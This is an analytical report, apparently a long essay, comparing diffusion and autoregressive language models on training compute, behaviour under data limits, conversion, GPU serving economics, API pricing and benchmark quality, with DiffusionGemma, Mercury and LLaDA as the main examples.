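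Smaller blocks limit parallelism, since a block of 4 tokens can yield at most 4 tokens per pass, however good the model is. The model also has less text to the right of each blank to draw on, and less freedom to choose the order in which it fills the blanks. At one token per block, the gap would close by definition. Much of the fall from 12.8× to 3.0× therefore comes from making the model less of a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues treat 8 to 32 tokens as the main range because blocks of that size roughly fill a chip's idle capacity when it serves 8 to 32 requests at once.

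The 12.8× figure in the table is the relevant one for outcome C, which requires a model to refine at least 2,000 tokens as one stretch, because the full sequences tested were 2,048 tokens long. A model can satisfy outcome B with small blocks, which carry a much smaller penalty. DiffusionGemma's 256-token canvas lies between the sizes tested.

The gap persisted when Wang and colleagues tripled their largest training budget to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. For the encoder–decoder design with 32-token blocks, they had predicted a loss 0.294 nats above the autoregressive model's and measured 0.297. That budget is still small, since training an 8-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens takes about 2,000 times as much compute. They also used one random seed and the same learning rate and batch size for every model.

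The gap between their models seems smaller on benchmarks than in loss. Averaged over eight tests, full-sequence diffusion scored 40.9% with $10^{20}$ FLOPs, while the autoregressive models scored 40.5% with $3 \times 10^{19}$ and 41.8% with $6 \times 10^{19}$. Diffusion therefore needed only about three times the compute for a similar score. I would put little weight on that ratio by itself, because several of the scores are close to chance and the larger models of Sahoo and colleagues differed by much more.

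### Whether the curves would ever cross

In Wang and colleagues' fits, the full-sequence diffusion curve falls slightly faster than the autoregressive one, with exponents of −0.0659 and −0.0618. If both lines continued, diffusion would eventually catch up. Setting the two laws equal gives

$$C = \left(\frac{57.87}{40.95}\right)^{1/(0.0659-0.0618)} \approx 10^{36.6}.$$

This is more than $10^{16}$ times the largest budget in the fit, so the estimate is very sensitive to small errors. With the same losses at $10^{20}$, the crossing would move to about $10^{33}$ if the difference between the exponents were 0.001 larger, or to about $10^{42}$ if it were 0.001 smaller.

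The laws also predict a loss of 0.22 nats per token at the crossing. That is almost certainly too low for real text, because even a perfect model can't know exactly what a writer will put next. When Wang and colleagues added a floor to the law, the best fit put it at about 1.5 nats, though their five budgets weren't enough to determine its value. With that floor, the autoregressive curve was steeper than the curve for the encoder–decoder model with 16-token blocks (exponents of −0.147 and −0.131), so the two would never cross and the multiple would grow with scale.

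Von Rütte and colleagues report better prospects for diffusion. They tuned the learning rate and batch size as they scaled up, whereas Sahoo's and Wang's teams kept both fixed. They also compared masking, uniform noise and three mixtures of the two. Uniform noise improved fastest with more compute. Its loss was 3.2% higher than masking's at $10^{18}$ FLOPs and 1.7% higher at $10^{21}$. If that trend continued, the two would be level somewhere around $10^{24}$. A uniform-noise model with 10 billion parameters, trained with $10^{22}$ FLOPs, closely matched the prediction from much smaller runs.

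Their comparison with autoregressive models is weaker because it relies on a trend published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used different data and a different tokenizer. Von Rütte and colleagues note that the values aren't directly comparable. Uniform noise may well be a better choice at scale than the 23× figure suggests, but they don't give a new multiple. They also found that uniform noise calls for larger models and less text at a given budget, which would be useful if text became scarce.

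### If fresh text runs short

The multiples so far come from training on fresh text. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite a projection that developers may exhaust the supply of public human-written text by 2028. After that, extra compute would increasingly go into repeated passes over the same text. The researchers trained 200 autoregressive and diffusion models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models reached their best loss of 3.71 after 50 passes and then began to overfit. The diffusion models reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 passes and were still improving.

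A formula from earlier work on repeated data describes the difference. Training for $E$ passes over $U$ unique tokens is worth as much as a single pass over

$$D' = U + U R\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R}\right)$$

unique tokens. The reuse constant $R$ sets how slowly repetition loses its value. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated it at about 513 for diffusion and 32 for autoregressive models. (A table in the same paper gives 494 and 31.) By this formula, 100 passes are worth about 91 passes' worth of fresh text to a diffusion model and about 32 to an autoregressive one. However long training continues, the totals can't exceed 514 and 33.

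The compute that diffusion needs to catch up with autoregressive training grows roughly as $U^{2.17}$, where $U$ is the number of unique tokens. It is about $5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs for 100 million unique tokens, and extrapolating to 10 trillion gives about $3.5 \times 10^{30}$. That is about 100,000 times the $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs a model with 500 billion parameters needs for one pass over 10 trillion tokens. Extrapolating this far is very uncertain, but the law gives no reason to expect diffusion to catch up by 2030.

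The advantage also depends on how well researchers protect the autoregressive models from overfitting. Prabhudesai and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same mild weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. They tried dropping attention links and hiding input tokens in the autoregressive models, but neither closed the gap. Training them on 16 different token orders nearly closed it, which supports their view that diffusion benefits from seeing each text in many orders.

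Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, found simpler remedies. They trained models of about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. On six benchmarks, a plain autoregressive model averaged 46.8% and a diffusion model 48.1%. Stronger weight decay raised the autoregressive score to 50.0%, and randomly switching off some units in its feed-forward layers raised it to 51.3%. The diffusion model in this comparison was trained without either change, so the test now favoured the autoregressive model.

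Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, gave strong weight decay to both. Their models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss (bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Diffusion no longer leads in the second row. The remaining difference may not be real, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the loss. When Turok and colleagues rescored other full-sequence models, the exact losses were 0.05 to 0.07 nats below the bound, and a similar gap here would make the result a tie. Xu and colleagues tuned weight decay for the autoregressive models and reused those settings for the diffusion models, which might improve slightly with their own tuning. The two kinds of model also had comparable losses at 140 and 664 million parameters.

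A tie is still far better for diffusion than a 12.8× training cost. If text ran short and developers had compute to spare, training cost would no longer count heavily against diffusion, but it wouldn't give them a reason to switch. As with linear attention, they could also adopt the useful part without replacing the incumbent. Xu and colleagues added a second loss to autoregressive training, computed on partly masked text, and estimate that it is worth about 1.3 times as much unique data. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies other diffusion-style changes to autoregressive training. In both cases, the models still generate text left to right.

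### Converting a finished model

Most of these costs apply to training from scratch, which the developers of the largest diffusion models avoided. DiffusionGemma and LLaDA2.0 began as autoregressive models. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes an earlier case, Dream, whose developers kept the autoregressive method of predicting one position ahead so that the network would retain more of what it had learned.

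By a rough calculation, converting an autoregressive model to diffusion takes much less compute than training a diffusion model from scratch. Suppose conversion uses 10% as many tokens as the original training (DiffusionGemma's used less), and each token takes twice as much compute, as in single-network block diffusion. Training the autoregressive model and then converting it takes 1.2 times the compute of training the autoregressive model alone, compared with 9.6 times for training the same diffusion design from scratch with 32-token blocks. A developer that already has the autoregressive model needs only the extra 0.2. This comparison doesn't account for differences in quality, and DiffusionGemma scores below Gemma 4.

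iLLaDA, the fully bidirectional model mentioned earlier, took the expensive route. Its developers trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. At 8 billion parameters, that is roughly $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. If the 12.8× multiple held at that scale, an autoregressive model could have reached the same loss with about $5 \times 10^{22}$.

Developers might also train a model for both autoregressive and diffusion generation. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) recommends giving about 1/64 of the training weight to masked diffusion when the data repeats no more than 16 times. In its experiments, this did not reduce autoregressive performance, and the models did better at bidirectional prediction than models trained only on masked diffusion. If the result holds for large models, a frontier developer could prepare for diffusion at almost no extra cost.

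Training cost is therefore a much smaller obstacle to outcome B than the 16× figure implies. But a developer that converts its best model still has the autoregressive original, which so far has scored higher than the diffusion version. The developer has little reason to offer the diffusion version unless it is faster or cheaper to run.

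## When parallel generation is cheaper to serve

A diffusion model does more arithmetic per finished token than an autoregressive model, yet it can be several times faster for a single user. When a graphics chip (GPU) generates one token at a time for one person, it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, leaving its arithmetic units idle. A diffusion model uses those units to refine a whole block of tokens at once. Serving more users at once also uses this idle capacity, so the diffusion model's advantage shrinks as more people share the chip.

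### Memory-bound and compute-bound serving

To run a language model, a GPU has to move the model's weights from memory to its arithmetic units. When it generates one token for one user, moving the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* points out that the weights need loading only once per pass, however many requests share that pass. A server can therefore process a batch of requests in little more time than a single one. A pass is memory-bound when loading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, and compute-bound when the arithmetic takes longer.

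The roofline rule estimates where one gives way to the other. It divides the chip's peak arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth, and *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) calls the result the ridge point. For the H100, a widely used NVIDIA data-centre chip, Wang and colleagues put it at about 300 FLOPs per byte at 16-bit precision. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and each token position needs a multiplication and an addition with it, so processing one position costs about one operation per byte loaded. With $B$ requests in the batch and $b$ positions per request, the chip has idle capacity as long as

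$$B \times b < 300.$$

| Positions refined per request | 1 request | 8 requests | 32 requests | 128 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (autoregressive) | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| 32 (small blocks) | 32 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 256 (DiffusionGemma) | 256 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| 2,000 (outcome C) | 2,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 256,000 |

With one user, an autoregressive model needs about a three-hundredth of the chip's arithmetic capacity, a 256-token canvas needs most of it, and a 2,000-token stretch needs almost seven times what the chip has. *CDLM* (2025) simulated single-request generation on the older A100, whose ridge point is about 153 FLOP per byte, and found that autoregressive generation ran near 1 FLOP per byte and full-sequence diffusion near 439. A model that satisfies outcome C would therefore be expensive to serve as well as to train.

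The inequality covers only the weights. Each request also has its own KV cache, which batching can't share, and with long contexts the time spent reading caches can keep an autoregressive model memory-bound even in a large batch. A block-diffusion model reads the cache once per pass and generates several tokens from that read. Google DeepMind expects this advantage to matter most for agents that work with long contexts. The hardware trend also helps diffusion, since the ridge point roughly doubled from the A100 to the H100.

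### DiffusionGemma with one user

A model's generation speed is the number of tokens per forward pass divided by the time per pass. On an H100, with one request of 4,096 input tokens, a DiffusionGemma pass takes 13.56 milliseconds. Across seven benchmarks it yields 19.74 finished tokens on average, so

$$\frac{19.74}{0.01356\ \text{s}} \approx 1{,}456\ \text{tokens per second}.$$

The autoregressive Gemma 4 generates 204 tokens per second, or one every 4.9 milliseconds. Each DiffusionGemma pass takes 2.8 times as long but produces almost 20 times as many tokens, which makes the model 7.1 times as fast. Google DeepMind also reports that DiffusionGemma's passes take 3.2 times as long, counting only GPU computing time. Both models spend about another millisecond per pass on work such as converting tokens back into text, which lowers the ratio to 2.8 because it lengthens the short autoregressive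 pass proportionally more.

Gemma 4 reaches 303 tokens per second with multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, which cuts DiffusionGemma's lead to 4.8 times. That baseline is fairly weak because it averaged 1.40 tokens per pass, compared with the 3 to 6 that the same report gives for the best speculative methods. The lead also varies between tests. *DiffusionGemma* (2026), a launch post by Google DeepMind and the developers of the open-source serving program vLLM, reports 1,008 tokens per second on an H100 and a lead of only 2.6 times over multi-token prediction.

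DiffusionGemma's passes would be faster if its network were dense. Gemma 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and each token uses 8 of them. An autoregressive pass for one user therefore loads 8 experts per layer, while the 256 tokens of a canvas together use about 84. These layers take 4.3 times as long as in the autoregressive model, whereas Google DeepMind estimates that the equivalent layers of a dense model would take less than twice as long. Sampling also takes longer, 3.06 milliseconds compared with 0.56, because the model computes probabilities over its whole vocabulary for every position in the canvas.

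Speed also depends on the text, because predictable text takes fewer passes to generate. Without a thinking phase, DiffusionGemma generated 1,981 tokens per second on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 732 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

Users don't see the full speedup on short answers, because nothing appears until the first canvas is finished. vLLM's *Google/diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, an undated deployment guide, compares the two models on an H100 with one request at a time:

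| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 53 ms | 489 ms |
| Speed once generation is under way | 205 tokens/s | 1,282 tokens/s |
| Output over the whole test | 199 tokens/s | 375 tokens/s |
| Average time per request | 2.87 s | 0.88 s |

DiffusionGemma's output speed was 6.2 times that of Gemma 4, but only 1.9 times counting the initial wait. It still finished requests 3.3 times as fast, partly because its answers were shorter. Multiplying output speed by time gives roughly 330 tokens per answer for DiffusionGemma and 570 for Gemma 4.

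### Where the autoregressive model catches up

DiffusionGemma processes about 13 times as many positions per finished token as an autoregressive model, because it processes 256 positions for every 19.74 tokens it finishes. When a chip has no spare computing capacity, this extra computation leaves less for other users' requests.

Google DeepMind compared DiffusionGemma with the autoregressive Gemma 4 on one H100, varying the number of simultaneous requests. With few requests, DiffusionGemma produced more tokens per second, both per user and in total. At around 32 requests, Gemma 4 began to produce more in total.

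A rough calculation shows why the crossover comes at tens of requests, well before an autoregressive model fills the chip. In a dense model, one canvas would already use most of the idle capacity. More users would mainly make each pass longer, so total throughput would level off near that of a single user, who gets 20 tokens per pass. An autoregressive pass serving 20 requests also yields 20 tokens and takes little longer than a pass serving one. DiffusionGemma's crossover probably comes later than 20 requests, because 20 unrelated requests need far more than 8 experts per layer, which slows the autoregressive passes too.

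Google DeepMind replies that it had not optimized DiffusionGemma for more than one request at a time. The software used GPU routines unsuited to larger batches, and the sampler still processed the full vocabulary, even though considering only the most likely tokens should be much faster with little effect on quality. Better software could therefore move the crossover, but removing the 13-fold difference in computation would require finishing more tokens per pass or using smaller blocks.

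Ordinary deployments may not reach 32 requests at once. vLLM's guide recommends no more than 4, because higher settings run out of memory. For each request, the program reserves space for about 67 million numbers, one probability for every vocabulary entry at every canvas position. The limit comes from that setup, since Google DeepMind ran larger batches on the same type of chip.

Google and NVIDIA both promote DiffusionGemma but disagree about its market. In its documentation, Google recommends it for local use with few simultaneous requests and warns of "diminishing returns" on busy cloud servers. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, tells enterprise developers that the model's speed means lower serving costs and more simultaneous users. Google DeepMind's measurements support Google's narrower recommendation.

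### Tests by outside researchers

Early open models lost their advantage at far fewer simultaneous requests. In *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter block-diffusion model with Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B on an NVIDIA A800. When it filled several tokens per pass, the diffusion model was faster with up to four simultaneous requests for short prompts and up to two for long ones. The researchers used a general research library rather than serving software, so the exact crossover is weak evidence about current systems.

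*Optimus* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on shared servers. It compared SDAR-8B, which refines blocks of 32 tokens, with Qwen3-8B, the autoregressive model it was converted from. Both ran on an A100 with the same serving software. SDAR finished about 3.8 tokens per pass. With 16 or fewer requests at once, its throughput was up to 3.2 times Qwen's. SDAR's throughput stopped rising at about 16 requests, or 512 positions, which is well past the A100's theoretical ridge point and shows that the roofline rule is only approximate. Beyond about 128 requests, Qwen's throughput was higher, eventually reaching up to 6.2 times SDAR's. That is close to the difference in computation, since SDAR needs 8.4 times as much per finished token.

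Wei and colleagues then built a server, Optimus, that refines fewer positions per pass when traffic is heavy. They tested it with real chat prompts arriving at random intervals, and measured how many requests per second each system could take while keeping delays within 50 milliseconds per token for at least 90% of requests:

| System | Requests per second |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, autoregressive | about 2.6 |
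| SDAR-8B, 32 positions per pass | 2.60 |
| SDAR-8B, Optimus adjusting the number | 5.06 |
| SDAR-8B, 8 positions per pass | 5.54 |

With 32 positions, diffusion had no advantage over the autoregressive model, but with 8 it served about twice as much traffic. At a load of 4.9 requests per second, Optimus had an average of 25 requests in progress, so the test covered the range in which DiffusionGemma loses its advantage. Across all workloads, Optimus served 2.1 times as many requests as the autoregressive models.

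The size of that lead is uncertain because the autoregressive models ran without speculative decoding, which would also have used some of the idle computing capacity. The advantage of small blocks is more certain. They also reduce training cost, so a developer building a diffusion model for busy servers has two reasons to keep it close to left-to-right generation. Even then, it can't quite match autoregressive efficiency on a fully loaded chip, because a diffusion model has to process each token at least twice, once to predict it and once to store its keys and values. With 256 requests at once, Qwen was 9.3% ahead of Optimus.

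Diffusion also complicates scheduling. Amin, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs*, ran LLaDA-8B with an add-on for faster decoding on 100 school mathematics problems. The number of denoising steps ranged from 178 to 468, and none of four signals available at the start, including prompt length, explained more than 15% of the variation. An operator therefore can't easily promise a response time or group requests of similar length, although the length of an autoregressive answer isn't known in advance either. The GPU was computing only 24% of the time, and the rest went on instructions from the main processor. That overhead is about 7% for DiffusionGemma, so most of the overhead in the LLaDA test reflects immature software.

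Diffusion gives operators an extra way to handle surges in demand. *TeDiServe* (2026) presents a server that lowers the confidence threshold for finalizing tokens when a request is running late, so the request finishes in fewer passes. On recorded real traffic, this raised the share of requests finishing on time by 30.2 percentage points, with a small loss in quality.

### Which uses reward speed

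Voice assistants are a natural market for parallel generation because callers hear every delay as a pause. Ermon reports in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that OpenCall, which makes AI phone agents, cut its typical response time to about 170 milliseconds with Inception's Mercury models. Ermon is Inception's chief executive, and the figures come from customers the company chose to feature. DiffusionGemma's 489-millisecond wait for a first token would be a poor fit for the same job, so a voice model probably needs shorter blocks or faster first passes.

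Code editing also suits diffusion because much of the output repeats the input or follows a fixed format, which makes many tokens nearly certain from the start. DiffusionGemma needed only two or three passes in Google DeepMind's examples of debugging Python and extracting data into a fixed format.

A local device usually has one user, so there are no other users' requests to batch, but the gain from parallel generation depends on the chip. NVIDIA reports up to 150 tokens per second on its desktop DGX Spark. *DiffusionGemma-26B-A4B-it-AWQ-INT4 / vLLM / RTX 4090*, a user's benchmark notes, reports 525 to 575 on a consumer graphics card. On a Mac, DiffusionGemma generated 43 tokens per second and an autoregressive model 61, according to a repost of the newsletter As The Geek Learns' *DiffusionGemma*. This is a single informal test, but the roofline rule makes it plausible, since a chip with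 less arithmetic throughput relative to its memory bandwidth has less idle capacity for parallel generation to use.

Agents, which carry out long tasks through many model calls, could favour either kind of model. Each call often depends on the result of the last, so delays add up. Ermon reports that Augment Code, a maker of coding tools, cut the time to condense a long session from about 150 seconds to 27 by moving that step to Mercury. But *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) argues that limits on response time are based on the assumption that someone is waiting, and that agents working unattended often don't need them. Without those limits, an operator can run much larger batches, which favours autoregressive models. Agents' long contexts favour parallel generation, because batching doesn't reduce the time spent reading each request's cache. No published test yet compares the two kinds of model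 on long agent tasks at realistic load.

Reinforcement learning has a similar split. The model being trained produces thousands of trial answers, called rollouts, before each update. At first enough of them are running at once to use the chips fully, which suits autoregressive generation. Near the end only the longest are still running, and the next update may have to wait for them. Diffusion would help most then, and a model that can generate both ways could switch partway through.

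When nobody is waiting for the output, as in labelling documents overnight or producing synthetic training data, low cost in bulk matters more than response time. The operator can batch as many requests as memory allows, and diffusion's extra computation then adds directly to the cost.

### What API prices reveal

Inception lists Mercury 2.5 at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens, and an 80% launch discount cuts these prices to $0.04 and $0.15. Ermon compares the model's quality with that of cheap models from the largest developers, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic launched Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $1 for input and $5 for output, so Mercury's undiscounted output price is about a seventh of Haiku's.

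These prices show that a company is willing to sell diffusion output cheaply, but not that it costs less to produce. Mercury 2.5 runs at 1,107 tokens per second, according to Ermon. At that speed, one continuous stream produces about 4 million tokens an hour, which earns $2.99 at the full output price or $0.60 at the launch price. If a GPU costs $3 an hour (an assumed figure), one stream would roughly cover the cost of one chip at full price and lose money at the discount, before counting income from input tokens. Whether Inception makes a profit depends on how many chips the model occupies and how many customers share them, and its announcement gives neither number. A new company may also accept losses to win customers, while Anthropic's price includes a margin of unknown size.

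The price of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. With thinking enabled, DiffusionGemma used an average of 4,001 tokens per problem across seven benchmarks, compared with 7,207 for Gemma 4. At equal token prices, DiffusionGemma's answers would cost 44% less, but more of them would be wrong.

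## How good the released models are

The best released diffusion models are about as good as the small, cheap models that leading developers sell alongside their main ones, and they rank far below the top models. These rankings reflect differences in size, data and budget as well as the effect of diffusion. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma allow a cleaner comparison because they share starting weights. On tests marked out of 100, DiffusionGemma scores about 8 points lower than Gemma 4 on average.

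### From LLaDA to Mercury 3

The first large diffusion language models appeared in 2025. LLaDA had 8 billion parameters and open weights. Inception announced a coding model, Mercury Coder, in February and a general chat model in June (Birnbaum, *Introducing Mercury, our General Chat Diffusion Large Language Model*, 2025). Google DeepMind showed an experimental demo, Gemini Diffusion, in May. LLaDA 2.0 reached 100 billion parameters at the end of 2025, and LLaDA 2.1 was the same size. Mercury 2 followed in February 2026, DiffusionGemma in June, Mercury 2.5 in September and Mercury 3 on 19 October. iLLaDA, the fully bidirectional model trained from scratch, also appeared in 2026.

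Developers' choice of rivals is a good guide to where they place their own models:

| Release | Diffusion model | Rivals its developer or seller chose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemini Diffusion | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
| June 2025 | Mercury | GPT-4.1 Nano, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| February 2026 | Mercury 2 | GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| September 2026 | Mercury 2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
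| October 2026 | Mercury 3 | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 |

The Mercury 2 row comes from Microsoft Azure's *Mercury-2*, a catalogue page that compares only speed. Every rival in the table is a low-cost model. Mercury has kept pace as these models improved, with Anthropic's Haiku going from version 3.5 to 5.5 over the same period, but it hasn't reached the level of more expensive models. Ermon told Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, that Mercury 3 is "comparable to the Luna and Haiku models".

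Gemini Diffusion and Mercury 2 both compare better with other models on code than on science and reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* reports that the model roughly matches Flash-Lite on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems (30.9% to 28.5%), but trails it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (40.4% to 56.5%), and on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (15% to 21%). In Google DeepMind's tests, Mercury 2 at high effort beat Gemma 4 on LiveCodeBench (79.4% to 77.1%) but lost on GPQA Diamond (75.2% to 82.3%) and, by a wider margin, on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (48.9% to 64.8%). Inception doesn't publish Mercury's size or training data, so Mercury's weaker science and reasoning results may come from something other than diffusion.

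LLaDA 2.1, the largest open diffusion model, is harder to judge. It scored 80% on AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition for school students, but 45% on the much easier GSM8K. A model that does this well on AIME should get nearly every GSM8K question right, so the low score probably reflects a fault in the setup or the answer format. That makes LLaDA's other results in the same comparison less reliable.

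### Place on an independent index

Mercury 2.5 scored 12 on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5*. The median for models in its price range was 13, and it ranked 91st of 175. At the end of September, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), probably on the same series of the index. Mercury 2.5 was also well below the previous generation of large models. Google's, released more than seven months earlier, scored 30.

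It was also much cheaper. An average index task cost $0.06 with Mercury 2.5 and $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra, a 54-fold difference.

Mercury 3 had no independent score at launch (Constantin, *Inception's Mercury 3*, 2026). On Inception's benchmarks, it beats GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, a small model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Artificial Analysis has since moved its index to version 5, which gives Gemini 4 Argon 50 points, three fewer than before, so old and new scores can't be compared directly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By 18 November, Gemini 4 Neon was third on the index with 61 points, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

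There is little reason to suspect that any of these leaders uses diffusion. Dieleman, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote in August that modern language models are "by and large" autoregressive. Gemini 4 Neon generates output at about a tenth of Mercury's speed, which is consistent with its being autoregressive, although model size and server load also affect speed.

### What Gemma 4 lost in conversion

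Google DeepMind tested DiffusionGemma in both its autoregressive and its diffusion mode, which makes it possible to split the loss in two. The drop from Gemma 4 to the converted weights in autoregressive mode measures what the extra training did to the model. The further drop in diffusion mode measures the effect of generating in parallel. With thinking enabled, the scores were:

| Test | Gemma 4 | Converted, one token at a time | Converted, diffusion | Lost in conversion | Lost in parallel decoding |
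|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Tau2 Retail | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| MMMLU | 86.3 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

Tau2 Retail tests an agent that handles customer-service requests for a shop, and MMMLU tests general knowledge in many languages.

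The split is sharpest on AIME, but that result isn't typical. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so 15 points is between four and five problems. Across all 18 text benchmarks scored from 0 to 100, Gemma 4 averages 82.1, while the converted weights average 78.2 in autoregressive mode and 73.8 in diffusion mode. Conversion and parallel decoding each lower the average by about 4 points. On the agent test, conversion caused most of the drop.

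The split between conversion loss and parallel decoding loss also depends on whether thinking is switched on. With thinking off, conversion lowers the AIME score by 22.5 points, from 80.0 to 57.5, and parallel decoding lowers it another 6.7, to 50.8. This is almost the reverse of the result with thinking on.

Answer length may explain part of both losses. DiffusionGemma's answers were just over half as long as Gemma 4's. In autoregressive mode, the same converted weights produced answers about 72% as long as Gemma 4's. Models usually do better on hard problems when they reason for longer, and Google DeepMind accepts that DiffusionGemma loses some of that benefit because its answers are shorter.

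The training was also short and aimed at speed. Scores were still rising when the first stage of fine-tuning ended, and rising faster with thinking than without. But they rose with the logarithm of training, so each further gain of the same size would take several times more training. The reinforcement learning stage then taught the model to finish in few passes. Before that stage, extra passes kept improving the answers up to 192 per canvas, but afterwards they helped little beyond 48. A user therefore can't recover the lost points by giving the finished model more passes. Clashes between tokens chosen together also seem to cause only part of the remaining loss, because at 192 passes the model settles little more than one token at a time.

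Some of the gap comes from ordinary engineering faults. On MMMU-Pro, an image test not included in the average above, DiffusionGemma scored lower with thinking (54.3) than without it (66.0) because it often failed to write the marker that ends its thinking. The team found the fault too late to fix it before release.

Most of these confounders make diffusion look worse than it needs to be, but two make it look better. First, Gemma 4 might have scored higher if it had received the additional training that DiffusionGemma did. Second, several of the tests are too easy to show much difference. On GSM8K all three settings score between 96.3 and 96.7, and in September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because it was saturated. An average that includes such tests probably understates the loss on difficult work.

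The split may also be inaccurate. The extra training rewarded good denoising, so the converted weights may have lost some skill at left-to-right generation that diffusion doesn't need. If so, the table overstates the performance lost to conversion and understates the performance lost to parallel decoding.

### How many passes a problem needs

Some loss from parallel generation is unavoidable in principle. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can carry out only a limited number of calculations that depend on one another. Imagine a puzzle that starts with a number and applies the same rule $n$ times, each time to the latest result, with no shortcut to the end. If a single pass can work through at most $d$ rounds, the number of passes $T$ must satisfy

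$$T \ge \frac{n}{d}.$$

An autoregressive model that writes down every intermediate result makes at least $n$ passes, which is enough for any chain it has room to write out, but a diffusion model may make too few. If it makes 12 passes per canvas, DiffusionGemma's average, and follows $d = 3$ rounds per pass, an invented value, it could follow 36 rounds within one canvas. For a chain of 100 rounds, it would need 34 passes on one canvas or would have to continue into later canvases. With enough passes, the diffusion model can solve the same puzzles as the autoregressive one, but its speed advantage shrinks as the chain grows.

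This limit is separate from the lower bound that Kang and colleagues proved for tokens filled in together. Their bound comes from uncertainty that several tokens share. In the number puzzle every result is fixed in advance, so the bound is zero. A perfect predictor could therefore fill in all the results at once, but a real network has too few layers to compute them all in one pass.

DiffusionGemma can do much less sequential work than Gemma 4. It averaged 391 passes per AIME problem to generate 6,445 tokens, and across all of Google DeepMind's tests it used less than 5% of Gemma 4's passes. A shortage of sequential steps would explain why its mathematics scores fell so much and its general knowledge scores so little. This explanation fits LiveCodeBench less well, because answers there were longer, at 7,534 tokens, yet parallel decoding lowered the score by only 2.3 points. Perhaps programming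 problems contain fewer long chains of reasoning, or the model can repair code more easily than a derivation. Mercury 2 is a stronger counterexample. It generates several tokens at a time but scored 91.7% on AIME, above Gemma 4, so if diffusion models have such a limit, competition mathematics doesn't yet reach it in all of them.

Small mistakes also do more harm in exact tasks. Suppose parallel decoding spoils one token in 1,000 at random and nothing repairs the damage. A 1,000-token essay would contain about one odd word, which few readers would mind. But a derivation of that length would be free of errors only 37% of the time, and a wrong digit in the middle can make everything after it wrong. Once DiffusionGemma has finished a canvas, it can only correct an error in later text, as an autoregressive model would.

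In principle, a diffusion model can take more passes over each canvas when a problem is harder. Google DeepMind presents this as an advantage over autoregressive models, which do a fixed amount of work per token. DiffusionGemma took 9.1 passes per canvas on GSM8K and 17.1 on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, while its answers became about 13 times longer, growing from 883 tokens to 11,622. So it adapted to difficulty mainly by writing more, which autoregressive models also do.

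### Where free order helps

Left-to-right generation is awkward when the beginning of an answer depends on the end. Google DeepMind gave both models an arithmetic problem, $7 \times (\sqrt{111 + 10} - 3) - 9^2$, and asked for the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Gemma 4 began with −1, worked through the steps, arrived at −25 and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also started with −1 in its first pass, but it was drafting the reasoning at the same time, and it changed the answer to −15 and then to −25 before anything was final. It took five passes in total.

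The example shows a real difference in method, but its practical importance is limited because both models had thinking switched off. An autoregressive model that is allowed to think first can do the calculation before committing to an answer, and the leading models usually work this way. Generating tokens in any order matters most when the model has no room to write out its working, or when doing so would take too long.

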